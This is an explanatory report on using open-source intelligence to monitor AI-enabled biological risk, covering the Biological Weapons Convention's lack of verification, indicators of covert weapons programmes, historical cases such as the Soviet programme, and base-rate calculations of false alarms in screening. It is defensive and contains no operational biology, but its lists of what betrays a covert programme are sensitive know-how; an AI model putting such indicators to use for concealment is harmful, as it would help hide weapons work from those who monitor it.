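# Open-source intelligence for monitoring AI-enabled biological risk: methods and limits

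## What open-source intelligence is and what it is asked to find

Open-source intelligence is the collection and analysis of publicly or commercially available information to answer a defined question. In biology, that information includes scientific papers, patents, satellite photographs, trade records, job advertisements, disease reports and the technical documents that companies publish with new AI models. Analysts, now assisted by AI tools, search it for advances in what AI can do in biology, for breaches of the law on biological weapons and dangerous research, and for suspicious activity by states, groups or individuals.

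*The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued jointly with the CIA, defines open-source intelligence as intelligence drawn "exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses a specific priority, requirement or gap. Material gathered without such a question in mind does not qualify. The inclusion of commercially available information widens the field considerably, since high-resolution satellite images and shipping databases can be expensive but still count as open because they are on sale.

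Open-source intelligence is older than the internet. During the Second World War the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated and analysed Axis broadcasts, and finding and translating foreign media remained most of the job for decades. Ghioni, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Open source intelligence and AI*, date a second generation of the practice from 2005, when the Open Source Center replaced that service and digital tools began to dominate. Software can now extract names and topics from text, work out where a photograph was taken, map who works with whom and detect doctored images. The same review cites estimates that open sources supply 70 to 90 per cent of all intelligence material. These estimates measure the quantity of material across every kind of intelligence, so they are a poor guide to how much open sources can reveal about a hidden weapons programme.

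Secret collection, by contrast, relies on informants, intercepted messages and other material that its targets try to protect. The two kinds of collection support each other, and one purpose of open-source work is to help secret collectors. The US strategy calls open sources "the INT of first resort" ("INT" is agency shorthand for a collection discipline), a phrase that CIA's *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT* repeats. Outsiders can check an open-source finding for themselves, which they cannot do with an intercepted call.

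Treaty inspection also differs in that it gives officials a legal right to enter a site, read its records and question its staff. Open-source analysts have no such right and see only what somebody has published, sold or left visible. Routine disease reporting counts cases so that health authorities can respond to them. *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era*, from the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, describes a broader activity that combines health data with information on technology, security and policy and tries to assess a risk before a crisis begins.

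### The three targets

A capability advance is a change in what AI systems can do. In August 2026, for example, the chair of a Geneva meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans such weapons, pointed delegates to recent reports of AI being used in the design of viruses not previously seen in nature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the talks, records this. The work reported need not involve any wrongdoing. An analyst would want to know what the systems did, how much human skill the work still required, and who else can use them.

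Identifying a possible breach of law requires knowing the law as well as what happened. If a journal article describes experiments on a dangerous bacterium at a university that has no licence to hold it, the university may have committed an offence, but only if the country's law requires a licence.

Suspicious activity is a looser category. Suppose a military biology institute publishes regularly for ten years and then stops. It may have begun secret weapons work, but it may also have lost its funding or moved into classified vaccine research, which can be lawful. An analyst can note the change and look further, but can't identify an offence from it alone.

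Keeping these targets apart guards against an easy slide from "this is now possible" to "somebody is doing it".

### Where AI adds to the risk

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that AI systems help someone cause harm with a biological agent, deliberately or by accident. Two kinds of system matter here. Large language models are trained mainly on text and can answer questions, summarise documents and carry out tasks. Biological AI models are trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is a well-known example.

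Language models may widen access to expertise, since a person without years of training can ask one to explain a paper or help plan a project. Biological models may extend what experts can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting in Washington where more than 50 specialists discussed both effects. Several thought that language models lower the barriers to entry, while others concentrated on design tools that let sophisticated users do more.

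It is hard to measure how far either effect has gone. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and seldom write down, and experiments vary from place to place. In June 2026 GMF still saw a significant gap between AI systems' test scores and the ability to carry out complex biological work. But evidence in this field goes out of date quickly. One participant at the Washington meeting observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had used models built in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists warns against treating an impressive answer from an AI system as a real-world capability, and also against assuming that today's obstacles will last.

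The distinction affects where analysts look. If language models bring in newcomers, some people of interest will have no institutional affiliation, no publications and hardly any public record. Experts who use biological models are more likely to work in established laboratories, which leave a trail of papers, grants and job advertisements.

### Dual use and the test of purpose

Most of what those laboratories leave behind is ambiguous because of dual use, meaning that the same research, equipment or knowledge can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. A fermentation tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. In *Verifying the BWC*, a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute, Revill (2023) expects any offensive programme to be disguised as peaceful work. Revill also cites a Dutch remark from 1992 that nobody should hope to find a building with "biological weapons" on its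 notice board.

The law has the same ambiguity. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 parties. They undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, or to help anyone else do so, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty covers biological agents and toxins of any origin, in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", together with equipment and delivery systems designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. It contains no list of forbidden organisms.

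*The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that the ban on biological agents is not absolute. A laboratory that tests vaccines may lawfully hold a small stock of a lethal bacterium, but the same stock may be unlawful where no peaceful work accounts for it. Quantity also matters, because a research sample is easier to justify than a tonne.

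*The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) argues that the treaty's wording covers a pathogen designed by AI as fully as a natural one, because the test is purpose rather than technology. But purpose is very hard to prove. An analyst has to infer what somebody meant to do from evidence such as a photograph of a building or an invoice for a purchase.

States have disagreed even about what the ban covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. In the meetings that followed, according to Bijl and colleagues, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the Convention does not cover insects.

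### A treaty without inspectors

No international body checks whether states comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, though such bodies exist for nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. By Revill's figures, the International Atomic Energy Agency set aside about $164 million for nuclear verification in 2022, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons budgeted about $32 million for verification in 2023, enough to pay for 162 inspections of chemical facilities among other things. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of four people, which together with the treaty's meetings cost an estimated $2.1 million in 2023.

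Reading the scientific literature for signs of a biological weapons programme is an old idea, although the tools and the volume of material have changed greatly. In the early 1990s, a group of government experts examined 21 possible verification measures, from surveillance of publications to on-site interviews, and concluded that some of them would help in combination. Negotiators then worked on a binding protocol and envisaged an organisation of around 250 people making about 100 visits and inspections a year, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

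States instead have confidence-building measures, which are annual reports on laboratories, outbreaks and laws that the parties ask one another to submit. Many parties do not submit them. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that 136 of the 189 parties had filed at least once since 2020 and 60 had filed every year. As of mid-2025, 35 had never filed since the system began in 1987.

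More states are submitting reports. In a meeting transcript published by the United Nations (2025), the head of the support unit said that 62 states had never filed one as of 2020, and reported a record 113 submissions in 2024. The public can read fewer reports than these totals suggest, because a state may restrict its report to other parties. By mid-August 2025, states had submitted 102 reports for the year and restricted about 65 per cent of them, which left roughly 36 open to the public. Officials make little use of their access, and in a poll of about 60 participants at a workshop for national contact points, 7 per cent said that they regularly read other countries' reports. The paper *BWC confidence building measures* also raises doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

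A missing report is weak evidence of non-compliance. Smith and colleagues attribute under-reporting mainly to short staffing, administrative burden and turnover, and much less to political resistance. A complete report does not establish compliance either. The head of the support unit told delegates that the reports are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance.

A working group of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been discussing compliance and verification, among other subjects, since 2023. It decides by consensus. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its report, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. CBW Events lists the next session for 7–11 December 2026. The US has proposed an AI verification system,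 but Smith and colleagues found that the idea had not got beyond exploratory discussion as of March 2026.

### Other rules that people can break

The Convention binds states, so a private individual who makes a biological weapon breaks national law rather than the Convention itself. Article IV requires each party to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent such activity on its territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all UN members to have domestic controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors.

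Pathogen controls govern who may hold, use or move listed organisms, usually through registration or licences. Export controls require a company or university to get a licence before sending certain equipment, organisms, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many governments take their lists of controlled items from the Australia Group, an arrangement among exporting states whose guidelines are not binding. Research funders also attach conditions to their grants. In October 2024, for instance, the US National Institutes of Health announced requirements for buying synthetic DNA and RNA safely and securely with its money. A laboratory that ignores such a condition may lose its grant even if it has committed no crime.

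Breaches of these rules are often easier to investigate with open sources than breaches of the treaty. Many of the rules prohibit an act, such as holding a listed organism without a licence, and public records can sometimes come close to showing that such an act took place. But the rules vary between countries and change over time, so an analyst who alleges a breach has to say which rule applied, where and when.

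### From a question to a decision

The work usually moves from a question to indicators, collection, machine sorting, human checking, judgement and action. The question might be whether a certain institute has worked on organisms that its government's published reports leave out. The analyst first picks indicators, which are observable facts more common when the activity is present than when it is absent. One indicator would be papers that name an unreported organism and carry the institute's address. The analyst then collects journal articles, grant records and conference programmes, probably in several languages and far too many to read. A language model or a simpler program sorts them and flags some.

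Each flagged item is a lead to check, not yet evidence of wrongdoing. A person who reads the papers will rule out some leads, for example because a co-author did the experiments in another country or the article only reviews other people's work. Judging the remaining leads produces a finding, which is a conclusion stated with a level of confidence. Someone then decides whether to ask the government for an explanation, alert a regulator, publish, or drop the matter. The process often returns to the original question, since a weak answer tends to show that the question was badly framed.

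Intelligence services and police forces do this work, and can compare the results with secret material. Research institutes such as SIPRI do it in public. *Can everyone help verify the bioweapons convention?* (Jeremias and Himmel, 2016) suggested that sources available to anyone with an internet connection could supplement the treaty's patchy reporting, but conceded that sorting the information responsibly takes expertise. Much of the relevant data and skill is now in biotechnology, AI and data companies, as GMF observes. The Convention's support unit collects and circulates the treaty reports and trains officials to write them, but has no mandate to judge them.

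Sorting and checking both produce errors, and a few terms describe them:

- Base rate: the share of all items examined that really are of the kind sought.
- Sensitivity: the share of true cases that a method flags.
- Specificity: the share of harmless cases that a method correctly leaves alone.
- Precision: the share of flagged items that are true cases.
- False positive: a harmless item that a method flags.

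BioWatch, a US government programme meant to give early warning of a biological release in a city, often raised alarms after detecting microbes that occur naturally and had not been released. The Federation of American Scientists reports that these false positives undermined trust in the system and complicated any rapid response. A search of scientific papers can likewise produce a false positive by correctly finding the name of a dangerous organism in an article about a vaccine. Because harmless articles vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a method with high sensitivity and specificity can have low precision.

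## Choosing indicators of illicit biological activity

Analysts can sometimes use public records to answer a narrow question about one institute's work, but they cannot use them to determine whether a country is making biological weapons. To frame a narrow question, an analyst has to choose an institution, a period and a rule, and then work out what would look different if someone were breaking that rule.

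When US officials accused Cuba in 2002, they did not publicly distinguish the capacity for offensive research from evidence of a programme. Under Secretary of State John Bolton said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Secretary of State Colin Powell then explained that Cuba had the capacity to conduct such research. Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, objects that this capacity is no evidence of an offensive programme, since nearly every country in Europe has it too.

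Leitenberg then uses documents to check which laboratories Cuba itself had reported and whether outsiders had seen them. A 1996 Cuban paper named nine institutes, and Cuba's annual treaty reports named four with high-containment laboratories, which are built for dangerous pathogens. Two institutes appeared in both, making eleven in total. A group from a Washington research centre toured nine Cuban sites in October 2002, but it saw only five of the eleven institutes and missed two of the four with high-containment laboratories. This comparison doesn't show what Cuba was doing, but it does identify the institutes that the next visitors should have gone to.

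### Signals that lawful laboratories share

People choosing an indicator tend to check that it appears where the forbidden activity exists, but not how often it appears elsewhere. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), illustrates the problem with a fever. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but so many illnesses cause fever that it hardly helps to identify which one.

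Seeing guards at a laboratory that holds lethal bacteria gives an analyst almost no information about whether it is a weapons laboratory or a responsible vaccine laboratory, because both would probably have them. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing guards at a weapons laboratory divided by the probability of seeing them at a vaccine laboratory. Adding more signals of the same sort doesn't help much. Guards, fences and restricted entry may all be there because the building contains something dangerous, in which case they are not three independent warnings.

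Heuer's remedy is to list the possible explanations side by side and ask what evidence one should expect to see if each were true. When expected evidence is missing, the analyst asks why. The activity may not have happened, it may not normally be observable, somebody may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits every explanation, however alarming it sounds.

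### States and small groups

A state programme on the Cold War model needs money, buildings, a large staff and soldiers trained to use the weapon. In 1993 Russia's foreign intelligence service produced a list of warning signs that included troop training, secret military biomedical sites, vaccine stocks beyond peacetime needs and outbreaks of diseases foreign to the region. Leitenberg points out that the list describes a very large programme with every element at its maximum. It would have fitted the Soviet Union perfectly, but a modest programme might show only a few of the signs. A US military list from the same year compared weapons facilities with legitimate ones on 40 characteristics. Leitenberg thinks it separates the two reasonably well, but several characteristics, such as waste treatment and the position of air filters, are hard to judge from outside the building.

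Small groups don't fit either list. Moodie, Loeb and colleagues (2008), in *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs*, a study for the US National Defense University, argue that terrorists have different motives from states, can choose from a wider range of targets and need not meet military standards of effectiveness. National statistics don't help, because ten people will not alter a country's ratio of papers to scientists. Revill, in *Past as Prologue*, examines what might lead a group to adopt chemical or biological weapons, including the advantage it sees in them and their complexity. Europe has had relatively few serious incidents of this kind, so analysts have few cases from which to learn the warning signs. The useful indicators for a small group are mostly things that particular people do, such as making a threat, trying to obtain material without a plausible use for it, or running an unregistered laboratory.

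### Eight indicators for countries

In a 2008 study, Moodie and colleagues proposed eight indicators for judging whether a country might be doing covert weapons research. They did not expect any single indicator to supply a "smoking gun", but hoped that together the eight would make a strong enough case to justify a closer look. Swedish researchers they cite also found no single critical indicator, and rated leadership and political will as the most decisive factors, which are also the hardest to assess. Roffey, in *Biological weapons and potential indicators of offensive biological weapon activities*, agrees that indicators matter in combination and adds that monitoring from outside is very difficult without visits. The 2008 study supports its indicators with historical examples, but does not count how often the same signals appear in countries that have no programme. It therefore does not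 measure how well the indicators identify countries that do have one.

The first indicator is a known chemical or nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors' reports and government assessments publicly document many of these, and North Korea's 2006 nuclear test was public evidence of its programme. Germany, France, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all pursued biological weapons alongside other unconventional weapons. But a nuclear-armed state may have only a lawful biodefence programme, and public lists of suspected biological programmes are uncertain. SIPRI's *Reducing security threats from chemical and biological materials* (2008) attributes much of this uncertainty to disagreement over where defensive work ends and offensive work begins. The indicator has remained a fairly good clue to motive, but it changes too slowly to show when a biological programme starts.

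The number of high-containment laboratories has become a less useful indicator of illicit biological activity. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for dangerous or exotic agents that often have no treatment. Analysts can find many level 3 and 4 sites through building tenders, laboratory websites and treaty reports, but public health services and vaccine developers also need such laboratories. Moodie and colleagues suggest concentrating on those run by a defence ministry. But in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) consider watching only level 4 laboratories insufficient, because a weapon could come from a laboratory with a lower biosafety level.

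The sophistication of a country's civilian biotechnology is an even weaker indicator. Patents, company registers and clinical trial records document it in great detail, but most of the activity they record is meant to improve the country's economy and health. Moodie and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2008, writing that it had "come full circle back to intent". They also suggested a better indicator, which is a discrepancy between a site's declaration and the equipment known to be there.

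The next indicator is the manufacture of rare or unusual biological compounds, although most of the discussion concerns research. The study uses a US National Academies list of seven kinds of experiment that deserve review, such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective. Papers, patents and grant records can reveal such work. Vaccine developers and defensive laboratories may have sound reasons for it, and sometimes the reason is curiosity. The leader of a team that studied the 1918 influenza virus in the 1990s called it "by far and away the most interesting thing we could think of". This indicator has stayed useful longer than lists of organisms because it is based on what the work does. Zakaria and Naik warn that watchlists can create a false sense of security now that scientists can alter seemingly harmless organisms.

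Staff pages, job advertisements and graduate records would show whether there are more trained scientists than a defensive programme needs. An excess could also come from overstaffing, or from an institute that does civilian work as well. Nobody has settled how many scientists a defensive programme needs, so this comparison could reveal an excess of tens of thousands but not one of fifty.

Business transparency differs from the other indicators because it measures how much an outsider can see. Company accounts, licences and customs rules show how open a country's firms are, and a closed business culture may reflect weak regulation, trade secrecy or authoritarian habit. The indicator therefore works best as a correction to the others, since finding nothing is mildly reassuring in an open country but means very little in a closed one.

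The ratio of publications to scientists has become easier to measure as bibliographic databases have grown. In March 1990 the US Defense Intelligence Agency noticed that an Iraqi nuclear research centre was buying materials for genetic engineering without publishing anything in the field, and speculated that the centre belonged to a weapons programme. A lack of publications is much weaker evidence without such purchases, because a company protecting its products may also publish nothing.

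The last indicator is the pattern of contacts among scientists, visible in conference programmes and shared authorship. Moodie and colleagues would look both for unusual interest in sensitive topics and for groups that ought to be meeting colleagues but aren't. Far more of this information is online now than in 2008. But a lack of contact can have innocent causes, such as visa refusals, sanctions and small travel budgets, and analysts can easily start to treat a scientist's nationality as evidence. A sudden change in one group's contacts, compared with similar groups in the same country, is more informative than the level of contact.

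### Watching events or scoring laboratories

Zakaria and Naik shift attention from countries' general characteristics to events. Their indicators fall into five groups:

- epidemiological signs, such as unusual outbreaks or drug resistance
- similar signs in animals and food supplies
- security signs, such as odd laboratory purchases or the hacking of biological data
- medical signs, such as a sudden burden on hospitals or new countermeasures
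- geopolitical signs, such as abrupt export controls, military activity or drastic legislation

Public data can show many of these indicators quickly, but a natural pandemic would set off most of them at once. Many also appear only after an agent has infected somebody, which is late for a scheme meant to catch development. Zakaria and Naik say that only investigating an outbreak can demonstrate non-compliance. But the Convention also bans developing and stockpiling weapons, and under their standard a programme that never leaked an agent could not be shown to break it. Zakaria and Naik also propose a graded scale of compliance for states, but it mostly reflects reporting and safeguards, and a country with too few officials can score badly.

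Assessors can score individual facilities with the INTENT framework of Bijl and colleagues, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in November 2025. The name stands for indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Technical risk includes holding high-risk agents without justification. Executive oversight covers leadership, training and biosafety committees. Negligence covers a lack of plans, risk assessments or staff vetting, and transparency covers openness to peer review and audits. Assessors place the facility in one of four tiers on each indicator, with Tier 4 the most worrying, and can average the results. An overall Tier 4 might justify a formal investigation.

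The framework treats missing safeguards as a sign of intent. It acknowledges that this can blur the line between negligence and deliberate violation, and that poorer countries may struggle to meet the standards. Averaging the four scores can also hide a high one. A facility in Tier 4 for technical risk and Tier 1 for everything else would average 1.75, which falls between the two safest tiers. An analyst using open sources would do better to keep the scores separate. They would also have to leave many entries blank, because staff vetting and internal risk assessments seldom appear online and the framework relies on auditors who do not yet exist under the Convention.

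### What outsiders saw of the Soviet programme

The Soviet bioweapons programme is the largest known, so these indicators should work on it if they work anywhere. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), Smithson estimates that the programme involved about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians in 40 to 50 facilities. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. This test is favourable to the indicators because Moodie and colleagues used Biopreparat as their example of a staffing mismatch.

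Overhead photographs from 1957 showed military buildings on Vozrozhdeniye Island, the Soviet programme's open-air test site. In a 1965 report, US analysts used their own country's programme as a template and declined to call the island a biological test site, partly because its apparent test grids were small and did not resemble those at American proving grounds.

Scientific papers proved more useful. By the 1980s, reviews of Soviet literature had helped persuade US analysts that the Soviet Union was trying to genetically engineer pathogens, which was true. Yet Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, thought the estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". A conclusion can be correct even if the evidence available at the time did not justify analysts' confidence in it.

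The clearest public sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but a physician's account, the heavy decontamination and inconsistencies in published Soviet anthrax figures were all evidence against that explanation. US intelligence identified the source correctly but got the details wrong. A 1986 booklet described a probable explosion that released 10 kilograms, while according to Smithson, about 100 grams escaped after staff failed to replace a filter.

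Outsiders missed the scale and purpose of the whole program. The buildings at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, gave little outward sign of the huge factory inside. British and American officials had also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones, the reverse of the first indicator on the 2008 list. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in October 1989, showed that they were wrong. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992 with extensive detail on genetic engineering, production capacity and plans for use, though one American specialist dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy".

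The Soviet Union showed nearly all of the eight indicators, but it would have shown several of them without any biological weapons. It was a nuclear power with a closed economy, and the security services watched any citizen who travelled or met foreigners, so secrecy and isolation did not distinguish the weapons scientists from other people. The staffing mismatch was enormous, but the workers lived in closed cities that maps left out, and nobody outside could count them. INTENT's emphasis on missing safeguards would have helped little at the many sites with advanced containment, though their secrecy would have counted against them. The indicators that helped somewhat were the papers and the outbreak, and both needed support from people with inside knowledge. Similar reasoning can also produce false alarms. In 2002, US intelligence reported with high confidence an active Iraqi biological weapons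 programme that did not exist.

### If a programme needs fewer people

Some indicators depend on a programme's size, and AI might reduce the staff, space or equipment it needs. Moodie and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2008, before current AI. They argued that automation was cutting the number of workers in a facility, that production on demand made large stockpiles unnecessary and that a careful government would hide weapons work in the civilian sector. Zakaria and Naik add the possibility of several small laboratories with AI design tools. These arguments are about what could happen, and none of the three indicator schemes includes a measurement of how much labour or floor space AI would save a weapons programme.

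There is firmer evidence that size was never a dependable guide. By Smithson's estimates, Iraq's programme employed about 500 people, less than 1% of the Soviet programme's workforce, and it produced agents in buildings without physical containment barriers. An analyst who looked only for signs of a Soviet-sized programme would have missed Iraq's, which was this small without any help from AI.

If AI shrinks programmes, counts of staff and high-containment laboratories would lose the most value as indicators. Publication gaps would also become less useful, because it is harder to notice when five scientists stop publishing than when five hundred do. Indicators that compare a claim with an independent record should stay useful for longer. A site that makes much less than its equipment allows, or an organism that appears in papers but not in a treaty report, is odd whatever the programme's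 size. Signs of military preparation should also remain useful where a state wants a battlefield weapon, since its troops would still need training and protection. Those signs may never appear if a state wants only the option of building such a weapon later, or if a small group is responsible.

### A worked example

Suppose analysts are worried that a biology institute run by the defence ministry of Arvenia, an imaginary country, has done work since 2022 that Arvenia's public treaty reports omit. The possible explanations are offensive research, lawful defensive research, commercial work and careless reporting. Of the signals below, the unreported organism and the unexplained production capacity deserve the most effort, because each lets analysts compare an official statement with another record. The new laboratory and the old chemical programme would look much the same under all four explanations.

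| Indicator | Public source | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers name an organism missing from the treaty reports | Journal articles with the institute's address | A co-author did the experiments abroad, or the report form did not require the entry | Read the methods and author contributions, check the reporting rules, then ask the authors |
| Production capacity far exceeds stated vaccine output | Equipment tenders and annual reports | The plant keeps a reserve for epidemics or makes products for other firms | Look for supply contracts, export figures and health ministry plans |
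| Papers fall from 30 a year to 4 while the staff list grows | Bibliographic databases and archived staff pages | Staff have moved to commercial or classified defensive work | Search for the same scientists at other addresses and compare similar institutes |
| Staff disappear from international conferences | Conference programmes | The government has cut travel budgets, or hosts have refused visas | See whether Arvenian scientists in other fields disappeared at the same time |
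| A new high-containment laboratory opens | Building tenders and satellite images | The country needs to diagnose dangerous infections | Check its budget, its stated users and the next treaty report |
| Arvenia once had a chemical weapons programme | Government declarations and inspection reports | It dismantled the programme decades ago | Confirm the destruction records and treat the history as background |

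## Estimating how many alarms will be false

Checking six signals at one Arvenian institute might take an analyst a few weeks. Applying the same method to every biology institute in the world, or to every paper they publish, would produce more leads than anyone could check. Nearly all of them would be false alarms, even if the method seldom made mistakes. Before starting the search, an analyst can calculate the precision (the share of flagged items that are true cases) from estimates of the base rate and the method's sensitivity and specificity.

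### Screening two million papers

Suppose a program screens 2,000,000 scientific papers a year, of which 200 merit expert review. It has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. These figures are illustrative, and a real classifier's error rates would depend on the topic and the test.

The program flags 95% of the 200 papers that merit review, which is 190, and misses the other ten. It also flags 1% of the remaining 1,999,800 papers, which is 19,998. Only 190 of its 20,188 flags are therefore true cases, a precision of just under 1%. At 30 minutes a flag, checking them takes about 10,000 hours, or roughly a year's full-time work for six people. That is about 53 hours for each true case found.

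The same steps work for any search. As a share of everything examined, true flags equal the sensitivity times the base rate. False flags equal the error rate on harmless items (1 − specificity) times the share of items that are harmless (1 − base rate). Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

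Specificity is the share of harmless papers that a screen leaves unflagged, so "99% specific" does not mean that a flagged paper is 99% likely to be a problem. The two are easy to confuse. About 95 of 100 physicians made a similar mistake when researchers gave them a problem in which 1% of patients had cancer, and a test detected 80% of cancers but also gave a false alarm for 10% of the other patients. The physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive result at about 75%, when it was under 8%.

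Improving the program's specificity helps enormously:

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 190 | 19,998 | 0.9% | 10,094 |
| 99.9% | 190 | 2,000 | 8.7% | 1,095 |
| 99.99% | 190 | 200 | 49% | 195 |

Improving the program's sensitivity hardly affects its precision. If it caught all 200 papers with a specificity of 99%, its precision would still be just under 1%, though the ten extra papers might be well worth having.

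The least certain number in the example is the 200 papers assumed to merit review. If only 20 did, precision at 99% specificity would fall to about 0.1%, and if 2,000 did, it would rise to 8.7%. Analysts have some control over this number because they decide what "merits review" means. A looser definition raises the base rate, which increases measured precision without improving the program.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

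The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the program runs, the odds that a given paper merits review are 200 to 1,999,800, or about 1 to 10,000. The program flags 95% of the papers that merit review and 1% of the rest, so a flag is 95 times as likely for a paper that merits review. That number is the likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier to show how little an analyst learns from seeing guards at a laboratory. Multiplying the starting odds by 95 gives the odds that a flagged paper merits review, about 1 to 105, which is again a probability of just under 1%. With a specificity of 99.9%, the likelihood ratio is 950 and the odds are about 1 to 10.5.

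A likelihood ratio of 95 is strong evidence by most standards, but it isn't nearly enough to overcome such long starting odds. Suppose analysts ran the program on a small group of papers of which 1 in 10 merited review. The odds would start at 1 to 9 and end at 95 to 9, for a precision of 91%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the harmless papers in such a group would resemble the worrying ones more closely, so the program would make more mistakes. The gain is still a good reason to begin with a narrow question about one institute.

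The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for the US government, applies one hypothetical test to two groups. Among criminal suspects with a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who failed the test would be lying. Among employees of whom 1 in 1,000 was lying, 0.4% of those who failed would be lying. The review found that the base rate affected the number of false positives per true positive far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it did.

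### Adding a second check

There are fewer facilities than papers, but illicit facilities are also very rare. Suppose that 2 of 10,000 sites are illicit, and that a program looks for them in satellite images with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On average it flags 1.6 illicit sites and 500 innocent ones, so its precision is about 0.3%, and nobody will investigate that many sites thoroughly.

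A second check on the flagged sites, perhaps of their purchasing records, can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent, it will flag 80% of the 1.6 illicit sites and 5% of the 500 innocent ones. That leaves about 1.3 illicit sites and 25 innocent ones, which raises precision to about 5%. Each flag multiplies the odds that a site is illicit by 16 (its likelihood ratio), so two flags multiply them by 256.

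The improvement also means missing more illicit sites, because a site now has to fail both checks to stay on the list. Combined sensitivity falls to 64%, and the chance that both illicit sites stay on the list is only 41%. Analysts could instead investigate any site that fails either check, which would catch more illicit sites but produce even more false alarms.

Independence here means that the purchasing check is no more likely to flag an innocent site that the image check wrongly flagged than any other innocent site, and that the same holds for misses among illicit sites. This condition is hard to meet. A large vaccine plant, for example, may look suspicious both in photographs, because it has big fermentation buildings, and in purchasing records, because it bought the fermenters. If the purchasing check wrongly flagged half of the 500 innocent sites instead of 5%, 250 would remain and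 precision would be only about 0.5%. If it repeated every decision of the image check, precision would stay at 0.3%. Several news reports that copy one claim likewise count as a single check.

BioWatch, the US programme that samples city air for biological agents, had this problem. It declared an alarm when a sample tested positive in a screening step and again in a verification step. According to a 2015 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, BioWatch declared 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, and none came from an attack. Officials attributed most of them to a harmless relative of one of the target bacteria. For years both steps used genetic tests from the same laboratory network, so a sample of the relative that tested positive in screening would probably test positive again in verification.

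In 2011 and 2012 the programme adopted a stricter cut-off, screening tests that looked for different genetic signatures, and a verification test designed to tell the relatives apart. It had no alarms in 2013 or 2014. GAO did not establish that the changes were responsible, because the yearly number of alarms had already varied widely without explanation.

Analysts also have to measure specificity against the question they want to answer. Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny* points out that BioWatch's tests had accurately detected DNA from organisms in the environment. However, the question was whether there had been an attack.

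Combining methods can also remove more true cases than false alarms. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a system that merged three kinds of risk score. In the test data, 0.1% of transactions were laundering. Merging the scores reduced the number of alerts from 72 to 65, but the number of true cases among them fell from 64 to 59, so it removed five true cases and only two false alarms.

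Human reviewers can lose their independence too. The National Research Council warns that if polygraph examiners see earlier examiners' results before scoring a chart, they will agree with one another more often but probably be less accurate. Someone checking a program's leads should likewise judge each lead before reading the program's explanation.

Doctors often handle the problem by following a cheap test with a more accurate one, such as a mammogram with a biopsy. The polygraph review found no such follow-up test for spies. For laboratories, the best follow-up usually brings in new information, such as the full methods section of a paper or an answer from the institute.

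### False alarms in banking

Banks' monitoring for financial crime provides real data on false alarms. US banks must look for suspicious transactions and report them to the government, and most large banks use software to raise alerts for staff to investigate.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 US banks, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. The institute is an industry body that considers the current rules outdated. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. When banks screened payments and accounts against US sanctions lists, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or four in ten million, and some banks found no true customer matches.

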